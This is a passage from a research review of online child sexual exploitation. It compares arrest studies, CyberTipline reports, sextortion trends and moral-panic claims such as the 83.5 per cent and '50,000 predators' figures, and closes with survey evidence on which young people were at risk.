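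The crimes themselves changed much less than the number of arrests. Newswise's *National study finds large increase in arrests of online predators*, a summary of the 2006 wave, reports that victims were still adolescents, most offenders were still open about their sexual motives and 5 per cent of the crimes involved violence. Only 4 per cent of those arrested were registered sex offenders, so a check against the register would have missed nearly all of them. The main change was a significant rise in arrests of offenders aged 18 to 25.

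By 2007, many adolescents had profiles on social networking sites, and officials warned that predators would use them to find victims. Between June and October of that year, researchers interviewed police about more than 400 further cases and found none in which an offender had used information posted on such a site to stalk and abduct a minor.

The 2009 wave showed a larger change. *Trends in Law Enforcement Responses to Technology-facilitated Child Sexual Exploitation Crimes* (Wolak, Finkelhor and Mitchell, 2012) found that arrests for crimes with identified victims had doubled, but the growth was among offenders who already knew the victim in person. Arrests for soliciting undercover officers fell between 2006 and 2009, possibly because police had moved their effort towards abuse images. Neither this fall nor the earlier rise is therefore evidence of a change in how many adults were approaching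 minors.

*Are crimes by online predators different from crimes by sex offenders* (Wolak and Finkelhor, 2013) used the 2009 cases to compare adults who had met the victim online with adults who knew the victim in person and also sent sexual messages. Most cases in both groups were statutory rape or offences without physical contact, such as soliciting a minor or producing abuse images. Wolak and Finkelhor concluded that the crimes of adults who met the victim online were no more dangerous than those in the other group and needed no separate treatment.

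Other measures of sexual abuse fell while arrests for online offences rose. The rate of sexual assault that teenagers reported to the National Crime Victimization Survey, a large American household survey, dropped by 52 per cent between 1993 and 2005. That drop is hard to reconcile with a large increase in victims. But as Wolak and colleagues acknowledge, such measures mostly capture forcible offences, so they could have missed the growth in non-forcible offences that N-JOV found.

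### Reports to the CyberTipline

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run a national hotline, the CyberTipline, since 1998. The hotline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Companies sent 99 per cent of them, and the public sent the other 170,000 or so. American law requires companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement and child sex trafficking that they become aware of on their services.

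NCMEC defines online enticement as communicating online with someone believed to be a child, with the intent to commit a sexual offence or an abduction. It includes grooming, sexual conversation and sextortion. Reports of enticement rose by 158 per cent in 2025, to 1.4 million. The half-year figures below come from NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025), and the last column comes from its later publications.

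| Type of report | January–June 2024 | January–June 2025 | All of 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Online enticement | 292,951 | 518,720 | 1.4 million |
| Financial sextortion (part of enticement) | 13,842 | 23,593 | over 50,000 |
| Child sex trafficking | 5,976 | 62,891 | 105,877 (from platforms only) |
| Reports linked to generative AI | 6,835 | 440,419 | 1.5 million |

A change in the law explains part of this growth. Until 2024, companies had to report abuse material, but not enticement or trafficking. The REPORT Act, which took effect that year, added both and raised the maximum fines for companies that knowingly fail to report. Its effect is clearest for trafficking, where reports from platforms rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC calls the increase a direct result of the Act and believes the new numbers give a more realistic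 picture of a problem that already existed.

Enticement came under the same reporting duty at the same time, so part of its increase must also come from companies reporting behaviour that was already happening. The hotline received about 880,000 enticement reports in the second half of 2025 (the year's total minus the first half's), roughly 70 per cent more than in the first half. Offenders are unlikely to have become so much more active within six months. Five companies supplied more than three-quarters of all reports to the hotline, so a few large companies could produce such a jump by changing what they report. The published totals do not separate new offences from new reporting.

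Better detection can also increase the number of reports. Of the 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI, 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI division, which had found suspected abuse material in data for training AI models. Those reports contained no usable information about an offender or a victim. The discovery is important, but it does not mean that a million new acts of abuse took place. Among the remaining reports, more than 182,000 involved users who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. About 3,000 involved other kinds of exploitation with AI, such as grooming by chat.

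Duplicates inflate the number of files more than the number of enticement reports. Of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted in 2025, 48 per cent were unique, as were 28 per cent of the 26.3 million videos. Pictures of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Each copy can harm that child further, but the number of copies does not measure the number of children. The number of enticement reports may also differ from the number of children or offenders, because one offender may write to many minors and several people or companies may report the same offender.

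More than a tenth of industry reports also lacked enough information to establish where the offence had happened. NCMEC lists companies that left out this information in more than half of their reports, including Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. In 2025, 77 per cent of all reports concerned uploads by users outside the United States, and 9 per cent concerned uploads by users inside it. Dividing the 1.4 million enticement reports by the number of American children would therefore give a meaningless rate.

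Just over 800 of the enticement reports, or about one in 1,750, described an offender who had travelled to meet a child. This is a minimum, because a company that sees a suspicious message often cannot tell whether a meeting followed. Hotline reports are useful for identifying new methods and directing police to urgent cases. In 2025, NCMEC escalated over 53,000 reports to police because the case was urgent or a child was in immediate danger. The reports cannot show how common offences are, because nobody knows what fraction of them companies notice.

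### Financial sextortion

In financial sextortion, an offender threatens to spread a person's sexual images unless the person pays. NCMEC (2026) counted more than 50,000 reports of it in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024. NCMEC began tracking the crime only in 2022.

The REPORT Act affects these numbers too, since NCMEC counts financial sextortion as enticement and most reports come from companies. Comparing half-years gives a rough idea of the effect. Reports in the first half of 2025 were 70 per cent higher than a year earlier, when the Act was just coming into force. In the second half, when the Act was in force in both years, the increase was about a fifth. Companies were still adjusting during 2025, so neither percentage measures growth in the crime itself.

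Some of the growth is still probably real. NCMEC says that more children and teenagers are reporting sextortion themselves, which no law requires them to do. Among public reports that state the reporter's relationship to the victim, 94 per cent came from the victim or a parent. Publicity may have encouraged more victims to come forward, but the offence itself is real. NCMEC also knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who died by suicide after offenders had extorted them. This count includes only known deaths, and there is no reliable number of victims from which to calculate the risk to any one of them.

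The crime differs from the cases in the first N-JOV wave in almost every respect:

| | Crimes that began online, arrests in 2000–2001 | Financial sextortion, recent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Three-quarters girls | Mostly teenage boys |
| Offender's identity | Usually open about being an adult | Often a fake social media account |
| Aim | Sex, often presented as romance | Money |
| Pace | A relationship, often with repeated meetings | A demand as soon as the image arrives |
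| Physical meeting | Usual | Unnecessary |

Strangers who lie about who they are were rare in the older arrest files but are typical of this newer offence. A man who wants a continuing sexual relationship gains little by lying about his age, because the first meeting would expose the lie, whereas a blackmailer only has to deceive the victim until he has a picture. A warning about adults who slowly win a teenager's affection would not prepare a 16-year-old boy for someone who appears to be a girl his own age and demands money the same evening. NCMEC advises victims to get help before deciding whether to pay, because paying rarely ends the blackmail.

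NCMEC describes blackmailers who take a child's face from a public social media page or a school's website and use AI tools to make a sexual image, so the victim doesn't have to send anything. Information posted by a minor or a school can therefore lead to harm without any conversation. The offenders in the 2007 police interviews did not work this way.

Arrest studies lag behind this change. *Trends in Arrests and Investigative Techniques of Technology-Facilitated Child Sexual Exploitation Crimes* (Mitchell, 2025) reports on the fourth N-JOV wave, which covers 2019, three years before NCMEC began counting financial sextortion. Hotline figures are more current, but they may miss a growing part of the problem. NCMEC finds that offenders are moving victims more quickly to private and encrypted apps, some of which send it few reports or none, so the number of reports could fall even if offending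 does not.

Another newly reported crime involves violent online groups that befriend children and then force them to hurt themselves or others. NCMEC received more than 3,000 reports of these groups in 2025. That was more than double the 2024 number, largely because companies were reporting more of these cases. One mother told NCMEC that her daughter had said "I love you, too" to a group member who had made her injure herself.

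## How press and political claims compared with the record

While researchers interviewed teenagers and police officers, politicians and broadcasters described the danger to a much larger audience. The best-known claims came from two American scares, one about internet pornography in 1995 and 1996 and the other about predators on the social networking site MySpace between 2006 and 2008.

### Moral panics and how to test for one

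The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularised the term "moral panic" with his study of youthful hooliganism in post-war Britain. *Social media and moral panics* (Walsh, 2020) describes a moral panic as an episode in which people blame society's ills on "folk devils", a group they regard as moral outlaws. News coverage can reinforce the panic by making a marginal behaviour look common and vicious. The authorities then watch the accused group more closely and find more wrongdoing, which seems to confirm the reports. This could have happened with online policing, since undercover operations produced much of the rise in arrests after 2000.

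New media have often set off fears of this kind. Walsh mentions penny dreadfuls, pinball machines, comic books and violent videos, and notes that adults tend to see the young users as both threatened and threatening. Marwick (2008), in *To Catch a Predator?*, calls a moral panic over a contemporary technology a "technopanic". According to extracts from her article posted on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes internet regulation, the fear focuses on a new medium, adults treat young people's use of it as pathological, and they try to control either the young people or the companies.

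A fear can have all three features and still be justified. Marwick writes that she is not primarily concerned with the extent of the harm, although she judges the furore over MySpace disproportionate. To find out whether a fear was exaggerated, one has to compare its claims with the evidence on five points:

- how often the harm happened
- who the victims were
- who caused the harm
- how it came about
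- whether the proposed remedy would have interrupted it

A claim can be badly wrong on one of these and right on the others.

### The 83.5 per cent figure

On 26 June 1995, Senator Charles Grassley cited a "remarkable study" from Carnegie Mellon University in support of his bill on computer pornography (Congressional Record (1995)). He told the US Senate that researchers had surveyed 900,000 images on the internet and that 83.5 per cent were pornographic. *Time* magazine based a cover story on the same study.

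Marty Rimm wrote the study as an undergraduate and published it in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, which did not use peer review. According to 21stC's *Cyberporn study*, Rimm had agreed with the journal and *Time* that nobody else could read the study before publication. Hoffman and Novak (1995), two researchers at Vanderbilt University, then criticised it at length in *A Detailed Analysis of the Conceptual, Logical, and Methodological Flaws*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group that opposed internet censorship, included their explanation of the percentage in its article *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*.

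Rimm had counted only about 5,000 picture posts, in 32 newsgroups (discussion boards on a network called Usenet). He classed 17 of the groups as pornographic, and they contained 4,206 of the posts, or 83.5 per cent. That percentage depended on which groups he had picked.

The 900,000 came from a different set of data, Rimm's survey of 917,410 sexually explicit items, which relied largely on their written descriptions. Godwin's *JournoPorn* reports that most of this material came from 68 adult bulletin boards, and compares the method to judging all printed matter by the adult bookshops of Times Square. Internet users generally could not reach these boards. Grassley had applied the percentage from the newsgroups to the total from the bulletin boards.

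*Time* had printed the figures needed for a better estimate. About 3 per cent of Usenet messages contained sexually explicit images, and Usenet carried 11.5 per cent of internet traffic. Multiplying the two, as the EFF article does, gives less than half of one per cent of internet traffic. This is rough, because a picture uses far more traffic than a text message, but even ten times that share would be under 4 per cent.

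In *Finding Marty Rimm*, Elmer-DeWitt (2015) called the cover story by far the worst of his 35-year career and admitted that he had sensed the problem with the study while writing. Grassley removed Rimm from the witness list for a Senate hearing. In 1996, months after critics had discredited the figure, President Clinton still signed the Communications Decency Act, which sought to keep indecent material on the internet away from minors. The Supreme Court later struck down the act's indecency provisions.

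Marwick sees a direct link between media-fuelled panic and such laws, but the dates suggest that the study's figure mattered less than its fame implies. Grassley introduced his bill on 7 June, before the *Time* story appeared (ProPublica's *S.892*), so the study gave him an argument for a law he already wanted.

The claimed frequency was badly wrong, and Rimm had not measured children's exposure. Pictures on Usenet also arrived as encoded text, which a novice would have struggled to turn back into an image. But national surveys later showed that unwanted exposure to pornography was a real problem. The remedy, an American law, could not bind publishers abroad. Alfred Aho, a computer scientist at Columbia University, preferred controls that parents could apply where the material was received.

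### "One in five" and "50,000 predators"

Ten years later, the fear was that adults might use MySpace to find children. In February 2006 Chris Hansen, the presenter of NBC's *To Catch a Predator*, wrote that one in five children online "is solicited for sex by an adult", according to *The Online Predator Scare*, an article from the media-criticism group FAIR. One in five was the solicitation rate in the 2000 survey, which counted senders of any age. Going by the senders' apparent ages, adults had solicited roughly one in 20 of the young people, or one in 10 if every sender of unknown age was an adult.

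Newer results did little to correct the public impression of the risk. Cassell and Cramer point out in *High Tech or High Risk* that the 2005 survey found the share of young people sexually solicited online had fallen to about one in seven. NCMEC, which had funded the survey, instead announced on its website that young people were seeing more sexual material and harassment. The announcement was accurate, but news coverage had focused mainly on solicitation.

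The estimate that 50,000 predators were online at any given time has no known source. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales cited it in May 2006, and his office said that it came from *Dateline*, the NBC programme that broadcast *To Catch a Predator*. Hansen (2005), in *To Catch A Predator*, had credited it to "law enforcement officials". In WNYC Studios' *Prime Number*, a radio report that tried to trace the number, Hansen said that he had asked Ken Lanning, a former FBI agent, whether it was reliable. Lanning told the reporter that he didn't know where it came from and could neither confirm nor refute it, though he had thought it fairly reasonable. Spokespeople for the FBI, NCMEC and the Crimes against Children Research Center knew of no research behind it.

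Lanning had seen the figure of 50,000 in earlier claims. In the early 1980s, people commonly said that strangers abducted 50,000 children a year, but later research put the number at 200 to 300. Later that decade, some claimed that satanic cults sacrificed 50,000 people a year, more than twice the number of all murders in the United States. Nobody can show that the figure was wrong for online predators, because nobody had defined "predator" or said how to count them.

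*To Catch a Predator* made the number concrete for viewers. Adults posing as young teenagers chatted with men online and invited them to a house full of hidden cameras, where Hansen confronted them and police made arrests. Because the programme filmed only the men who turned up, it could not show how many minors receive such approaches. The stings were also poor police work. FAIR reports that NBC paid Perverted Justice, an activist group, to help with them. Texas prosecutors dropped the charges against 24 suspects, and a district attorney said the activists' involvement had made the chat logs useless in court (Reason's *Dateline's Predators*). Another suspect killed himself when police and a camera crew came to his home. NBC stopped making the programme in 2008.

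The men on the programme at least resembled those in the police files, who mostly travelled to meet young teenagers without hiding that they were adults. Other broadcasters made claims that were further from the evidence. Bill O'Reilly told Fox News viewers in 2007 that children who met people online were being molested, murdered and kidnapped "every day". The first wave of N-JOV had found no forcible abductions and few cases of violence. A CBS reporter said in 2005 that when a child was missing, a convicted sex offender was probably responsible. Benjamin Radford replied in an article on the website of the Center for Inquiry (2006), a sceptics' organisation, that this was among the least likely explanations, far behind running away, getting lost or abduction by a relative.

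Congress considered the Deleting Online Predators Act (DOPA), which never became law, in this climate. The bill would have made schools and libraries block "social software" on their computers, a category that Marwick says would have included wikis and community forums as well as MySpace. Adolescents could still have used the same sites at home, and the block would not have protected them from offenders they already knew. Marwick also expected a ban to discourage teenagers from telling adults when something went wrong.

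### The Task Force and age verification

State attorneys general instead wanted social networking sites to verify their users' ages. According to the *Task Force Project Plan* (2008), MySpace and 49 attorneys general announced an agreement in January 2008 to set up the Internet Safety Technical Task Force. Harvard's Berkman Center directed the work. The members included social networking companies that stood to pay for age verification, such as MySpace and Facebook, and firms that stood to profit from it by selling identity checks, such as Aristotle and IDology. Google and several child-safety groups were also members.

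In its final report, *Enhancing Child Safety and Online Technologies* (2008), the Task Force called bullying and harassment, mostly by peers, the most frequent threats to minors. It said sexual predation by adults remained a concern, but the known cases typically involved adolescents past puberty who knew they were going to meet a man for sex. Social networking sites were not the most common place for solicitation. The minors at greatest risk often had difficulties in other parts of their lives. The Task Force acknowledged that much of the research on police cases predated social networking, and asked the police to share newer data.

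A board of technology experts reviewed 40 products, including tools for age verification, filtering, text analysis and biometrics. The board was cautiously optimistic about the field overall, but almost all the products raised privacy or security problems. The Task Force also warned that products requiring money or an attentive parent might not reach the most vulnerable minors.

The Internet Safety Technical Task Force concluded that age verification systems did not seem to offer substantial help against sexual solicitation, and it declined to endorse any single technology. The main passages appear in Technology Liberation Front's *Internet Safety Technical Task Force Releases Final Report* (2009), a post by one of the members. Systems of the time usually checked a person's details against public records, which exist for most adults but few children. They could therefore keep minors out of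 a site for adults, but could not create a space that admitted only minors. They also worked best when people wanted to prove who they were, as shoppers do. An adult looking for children would not want to, and could use someone else's identity.

The arrest files also suggest that showing victims the offender's verified age would have told most of them nothing new. Few of the offenders had posed as teenagers, so most victims already knew they were talking to an adult. Verification could have helped these victims only by preventing the contact, and for that the site would have had to verify the minors too.

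The *New York Times* covered the report under the headline "Report Calls Online Threats to Children Overblown". Attorneys general responded in a *Wall Street Journal* interview headed "The Case for Age Verification", and *PC World* headed its article "Study Accused of Exaggerating Kids Online Safety". Collier (2009), in *Key crossroads for Net safety*, noted that the attorneys general had been prescribing age verification for two and a half years. Collier, a member of the Task Force, thought it had instead worked towards diagnosing the problem.

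### Finkelhor's "juvenoia"

In a 2010 talk, David Finkelhor, who had led the first national survey and advised the Task Force, called the wider pattern "juvenoia", meaning an exaggerated fear of the influence of social change on young people (Collier, 2011, *‘Juvenoia,’ Part 1*). He accepted that there were dangers online and supported hotlines, an active police presence and safer site design, but he rejected the claim that the internet itself makes young people's lives more dangerous. He said that a fairly safe city still needs a police force, and that nobody has to call the city especially dangerous to justify one.

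Sexual abuse of minors fell by 58 per cent between 1992 and 2008, and bullying, teenage pregnancy, drug use, youth crime and suicide also declined. Finkelhor argued that if the internet were so harmful, the harm should have shown up in these national figures as young people went online. He also suggested that the internet might protect young people by relieving boredom, preserving evidence of wrongdoing and putting more steps between an impulse and an act, though he called these ideas speculative.

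He also tried to explain why the fear spreads so easily. Parents of every outlook feel that they are raising children against the surrounding culture, and the internet exposes children to countless strangers' values at any hour. According to the second part of Collier's account on NetFamilyNews, politicians and organisations can win votes, funds or attention by exaggerating a danger, while children have little political influence to object.

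National trends are weak evidence about any single cause. Abuse could have fallen for other reasons, and might have fallen further without the internet. If its fall counts in the internet's favor, then the rise in the suicide rate among American teenagers in the 2010s counts against smartphones. Finkelhor had a stronger case when he asked for a high standard of evidence from anyone who says that children's lives are getting worse. The falling figures do not prove the internet harmless, but because of them, the burden of proof was on those who claimed a general increase in danger.

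### Where the reassurance went too far

The attorneys general had reason to doubt the research. The best-known arrest data came from 2000 and 2001, before MySpace existed, and the latest national survey of young people dated from 2005. Later studies mostly supported the Task Force, finding that solicitation kept falling and that the arrests of 2006 involved much the same kind of crime, but nobody could have been sure of that in 2008. The Task Force's reassuring conclusions eventually went out of date as financial sextortion by strangers using false identities spread.

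Some of those correcting the exaggerations also made errors. Rizo, in *AGs' study*, reported that few solicitations came from adults, but young people in the 2005 survey judged 39 per cent of the senders to be 18 or over. FAIR said minors made 82 per cent of the contacts in the 2000 survey, when the figure was 48 per cent. Cassell and Cramer wrote that most solicitations in 2005 came from family, family friends and peers "rather than strangers", although by their own account only 14 per cent came from people the young person knew offline. The Task Force correctly stated that peers and young adults sent at least 90 per cent of solicitations where the age was known, but this was easy to misread because a "young adult" could be a man of 25 writing to a girl of 13.

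Solicitations can be harmful even when the sender is a minor. Reason (2006) described solicitations between minors as the online equivalent of "adolescent fumbling". Minors sent 43 per cent of all solicitations in 2005 and 40 per cent of those that distressed the recipient, according to the table that Cassell and Cramer reproduce.

The alarm may also have contributed to the fall in solicitation by encouraging safety education and prosecutions. The Task Force gave the attorneys general much of the credit for new safety measures on the leading social networking sites. If a warning leads people to take precautions, a low rate of harm afterwards does not show that the warning was groundless.

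Carl Bialik of the *Wall Street Journal* told WNYC Studios that dubious numbers about child abuse survive because anyone who challenges them risks seeming to side with the abusers. But calling a fear a "panic" can also be a way to avoid looking at the evidence. A company that wants to avoid regulation can describe every complaint as hysteria, and a parent with a real case then has to overcome the distrust that other people's bad statistics have created.

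The Task Force's conclusion about age verification applied to the technology of its time. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) describes age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age, as only now being widely deployed. *Report on the use of age assurance*, from the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, finds rapid adoption in the UK but offers only early findings on how well the methods work. Better technology could remove the old problem of verifying minors, but it would still do little about classmates, relatives and other offenders whom the victim knows in person.

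### A real danger with the wrong typical case

The people who raised the alarm were right that adults were using the internet to reach minors for sex, and that this was a serious crime even without force, but they built warnings and laws around an unusual case. A 2006 public service advertisement, described by Cassell and Cramer, shows a man in a dark room posing online as a 16-year-old and arranging to meet a 13-year-old girl after football practice. The girl's age was realistic, but few of the men in the arrest files had pretended to be teenagers. The advertisement would have taught a girl that a boy online might be a man, but it would not have prepared her for a man who gave his real age and told her he loved her. Neither a school filter nor proof of his age would have changed how she felt about him. The scenario in the advertisement is closer to today's financial sextortion.

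## Which traits and behaviours predicted harm

Safety campaigns in the 2000s mainly told young people to keep personal information off the internet and not to talk to strangers there. Researchers could test both rules with the Youth Internet Safety Surveys, because interviewers had asked young people about their own behaviour as well as about solicitation and harassment. They found little support for the rule about personal information, and much stronger support for the rule about strangers with some kinds of contact than with others.

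### What young people did online

*Internet Prevention Messages* (Ybarra, Mitchell and colleagues, 2007) analysed interviews with 1,497 internet users aged 10 to 17 from the 2005 survey. It tested whether each of nine behaviours was associated with receiving an unwanted sexual solicitation or being harassed in the past year, which 20 per cent of the young people reported. The first column of odds ratios below adjusts for demographic differences and internet use. The second also adjusts for how many of the other eight behaviours the young person reported.

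| Behaviour in the past year | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for other behaviours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Posted personal information six or more times | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Sent personal information to someone met online six or more times | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Downloaded images from a file-sharing program | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Visited a pornographic site on purpose | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Had two or more contacts on a buddy list known only online | 3.4 | 1.7 |
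| Talked about sex once or twice with someone known only online | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Made rude or nasty comments | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Met people online in three or more ways | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| Harassed or embarrassed someone three or more times | 7.9 | 4.6 |

The first four figures in the second column are too close to 1 to be clear evidence of a link. Posting personal information looked risky mainly because young people who did it a lot also did other things on the list. It was also ordinary behaviour, since 55 per cent of the sample had posted something such as a name, age or picture.

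The number of different behaviours young people reported predicted victimisation more strongly than most single behaviours did. Those who reported three had 5.0 times the odds of victimisation of those who reported none, and those who reported four had 11.3 times the odds. In their 2008 review, Wolak and colleagues describe these groups as 5 and 11 times more likely to be victims, which overstates the difference in risk because victimisation was common. The 28 per cent of young people who reported four or more behaviours had 6.9 times the odds of everyone else. Since a fifth of the whole sample were victims, this means about 44 per cent of those reporting four or more behaviours were victims, compared with 10 per cent of the rest, or roughly four times the risk.

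Most of these incidents were fairly mild. *Youth Internet Users at Risk for the Most Serious Online Sexual Solicitations* (Mitchell, Finkelhor and Wolak, 2007) looked only at aggressive solicitations, in which the sender made contact offline or tried to. Sending personal information to people met online predicted these solicitations, as did talking about sex online, using chat rooms and having suffered physical or sexual abuse. The difference from Ybarra's result is plausible, because a stranger needs a young person's number to telephone them. But the young person may have sent the number during the solicitation, in which case sending it was part of the incident, not a cause of it.

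Talking to strangers carried very different risks depending on what else a young person did. Wolak, Finkelhor and Mitchell (2008), in *Is Talking Online to Unknown People Always Risky?*, divided the young people who communicated online in 2005 into four groups:

| Whom they talked to online | Share of young people (%) | Received an aggressive solicitation (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only people they knew in person | 51 | 1 |
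| Also strangers met through friends or family | 10 | 4 |
| Also other strangers, with fewer than five risky behaviours | 21 | 6 |
| Also other strangers, with five or more risky behaviours | 17 | 15 |

A rule against all contact with strangers would have applied to almost half of these young people, most of whom had received no aggressive solicitation. Even in the last group, 85 per cent had received none.

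The evidence on posting is too thin to justify the confident advice later based on it. In their review, Wolak and colleagues cite a 2007 survey in which teenagers with online profiles or photos heard from strangers more often, but did not have more contacts that scared them or made them uncomfortable. They call this literature slim and acknowledge that particular kinds of pictures might carry a risk nobody had measured. All of this research concerned unwanted contact, and none of it covered blackmailers who turn a public photograph into a fake sexual image.

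### Earlier abuse, family conflict and low mood

Past abuse predicted online victimisation more consistently than any other part of a young person's history. In Ybarra's analysis, physical or sexual abuse in the past year had an odds ratio of 5.2, which fell only to 4.2 after adjustment for all nine online behaviours. This suggests that most of the association came from something other than those behaviours.

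The 2021 survey of young adults supports the same conclusion. *Predictors of Online Child Sexual Abuse in a U.S. National Sample* (Turner, Finkelhor and Colburn, 2023) compared respondents by what had happened to them before they turned 13. Among those who had been sexually abused in person by that age, 54 per cent also reported online sexual abuse before 18, compared with 13 per cent of the others. The rate was 40 per cent among those who had experienced early maltreatment at home and 35 per cent among those who had experienced early bullying. In each case, the rate among those without that experience was about 12 per cent.

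These misfortunes often occur together, so Turner and colleagues put them into one model and added risky online behaviour. They measured that behaviour by how often respondents had visited pornographic sites, met an online contact in person, pretended to be a different kind of person or sent insults, and counted the top tenth as high-risk. In this model, high-risk behaviour had the largest odds ratio, at 4.2, compared with 2.4 for early sexual abuse and 2.0 for four or more other adversities, such as a parent's imprisonment or homelessness. Bullying and maltreatment no longer had a clear independent link.

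Part of the effect of earlier mistreatment may therefore come from what young people later do online. Turner and colleagues estimated that risky behaviour accounted for 27 per cent of the link with bullying, 24 per cent of that with maltreatment and 14 per cent of that with sexual abuse, which leaves most of each link unexplained. Wolak and colleagues' review suggests that abuse can leave a young person hungry for affection and less able to recognise an improper advance, but none of these surveys tested that idea.

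Most factors that predicted online abuse also predicted in-person abuse, often more strongly. High early adversity roughly doubled the relative risk of having suffered only online abuse and multiplied the risk of having suffered both kinds by six. Low parental education, however, predicted online abuse more strongly than in-person abuse. Of the respondents whose parents had not finished high school, 47 per cent reported online abuse, but this group had only 130 people.

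Conflict with parents had a weaker link. Ybarra and colleagues measured it by how often a parent nagged, yelled or took away privileges, and found an odds ratio of 2.2, or 1.6 after adjusting for online behaviour and other problems. *Risk Factors for and Impact of Online Sexual Solicitation of Youth* (Mitchell, Finkelhor and Wolak, 2001) found no link in the 2000 survey between solicitation and household rules, checks on the screen or filtering software. Parents may have tightened the rules after something went wrong, which would hide any benefit from them in a survey taken at one time.

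Depression was more strongly linked to how young people used the internet than to whether they were victimised. In Ybarra's study, young people with high scores for withdrawal or depression had 2.2 times the odds of victimisation, but the adjusted figure of 1.7 was compatible with no link. Few of them scored that high, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The odds of a high score were 4.7 times as high among those who talked freely with strangers and took many other risks as among those who kept to people they knew, though only 8 per cent of the riskier group scored that high.

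Loneliness has the least numerical support of the commonly named risk factors. In their review, Wolak and colleagues cite studies in which adolescents who used chat rooms were more likely to be lonely, sad or in conflict with their parents, and suggest that shy young people went there for company they lacked. Most offenders in the first arrest study had met their victims in chat rooms, so loneliness could have increased the opportunity for harm. These findings do not show how much more often lonely adolescents came to harm.

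### Age, sex and minority status

Girls received more solicitations than boys in every American survey. In 2000, 27 per cent of girls and 12 per cent of boys received one, and the gap remained after Mitchell and colleagues adjusted for time online, chat rooms and talking to strangers. European results are similar. *Young people's experiences with sexual messages online*, an EU Kids Online report on 12,611 adolescents aged 12 to 16 in 18 countries, found that those who received unwanted sexual requests tended to be girls and to be older. They also tended to have more emotional problems and were less likely to feel safe at home.

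The evidence on race is less consistent. In *Online Requests for Sexual Pictures from Youth* (2007), Mitchell, Finkelhor and Wolak singled out Black girls as a group that needed targeted prevention, but Turner and colleagues found no significant racial differences in online sexual abuse as a whole.

Young people in sexual or gender minorities reported much more abuse than other young people. Boys made up a quarter of the victims in the first arrest study, and in most of their cases the police files indicated that the boy was gay or questioning his sexuality. According to Wolak and colleagues' review, stigma and isolation led some of these boys to look for answers or partners online, where they met adults who exploited them.

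*Prevalence of Technology-Facilitated Abuse Among Sexual and Gender Minority Youths* (Turner, Finkelhor and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the 2021 survey, compared five groups directly. It used a broad measure of abuse that included solicitation by peers and cyberstalking. The last column adjusts for abuse, bullying and other adversity before the age of 13. People whose gender differs from their sex at birth, or who identify as neither men nor women, appear only in the gender minority group.

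| Group | Any such abuse before 18 (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for early adversity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heterosexual men | 12.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sexual minority men | 25.1 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Heterosexual women | 36.9 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Gender minority people | 53.4 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Sexual minority women | 55.3 | 8.3 | 5.9 |

Turner and colleagues conclude that early adversity largely explains the higher risk of sexual minority men and gender minority people, because neither group's adjusted odds ratio differs significantly from 1. This is a little too strong for the gender minority group, which had only 57 members and an adjusted odds ratio of 3.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.0 to 12.4). Early adversity accounts for much of that group's excess risk, but a large difference may remain.

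Comparing sexual minority women with heterosexual men combines the effects of being female and of minority status. Dividing the minority women's odds ratio by that of heterosexual women isolates the effect of minority status. The resulting ratio was about 2.1 before the adjustment, about 1.7 after it, and about 1.4 when early puberty, sexting and risky online behaviour were added to the model. Minority youths sexted and took online risks more often than others, but much of their disadvantage had begun earlier, when other people mistreated them in person.

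### Who was approached and who was upset

Older teenagers were more likely to receive a solicitation, but younger children were more likely to be distressed by one. Mitchell and colleagues give the numbers for both stages in the 2000 survey:

| Age | Young people surveyed | Received a solicitation | Very upset or afraid | Distressed, as a share of those solicited (%) | Distressed, as a share of everyone surveyed (%) |
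|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 to 13 | 558 | 66 | 26 | 39 | 4.7 |
| 14 to 17 | 942 | 220 | 46 | 21 | 4.9 |

A 12-year-old was about half as likely as a 16-year-old to receive a solicitation, but about as likely to have had a seriously upsetting one, because younger children who were solicited were more often seriously upset. Ranking age groups by exposure alone would miss this. Distress was also more common when the sender tried to make contact offline, and when the message arrived on a computer in someone else's home.

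*When adolescents receive sexual messages on the internet*, a European study by Livingstone and Görzig (2014), found a similar split for sexual messages in general. The 11- to 16-year-olds most likely to see or receive such messages were older, had more psychological difficulties, sought more thrills and behaved more riskily online and offline. Those who were harmed by the messages were more often younger, female and less inclined to seek thrills. Risky behaviour did not predict harm, and only psychological difficulties raised the chance of both exposure and harm.

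Children mostly had pleasant experiences when they met online contacts in person, although adults regard such meetings as dangerous. *EU Kids Online 2020* (Smahel, MacHackova and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 25,101 children aged 9 to 16 in 19 countries between 2017 and 2019. The share who had met someone in person whom they had previously known only online ranged from 5 per cent in France to 25 per cent in Serbia. Of these children, 52 to 86 per cent, depending on the country, said they were happy afterwards, according to *EU Kids Online 2020 finds more risk to children online* (2020), a summary on a London School of Economics blog. Many of the people they met may have been other children, and the minority who had a bad experience could still have come to serious harm.

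The share of children who said that something online had bothered or upset them in the past month rose from 7 per cent in the 2020 results to 23 per cent in *The EU Kids Online 2026 comparative study*. These figures cover everything online, including violent images and material about self-harm, each of which well over a third of children had seen. They do not show a rise in harm from strangers, but the older figures on how rarely exposure led to distress may no longer hold.

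The type of incident mattered more than who did it. In a 2023 analysis of emotional impact, Finkelhor and colleagues asked young adults how afraid, ashamed, alone or otherwise upset they had felt during each of 2,056 childhood episodes, and combined the answers into a score with an average near zero. Threats to share a sexual image scored 0.84, taking one without consent 0.83, and sharing one without consent 0.71. Unwanted solicitation scored −0.46.

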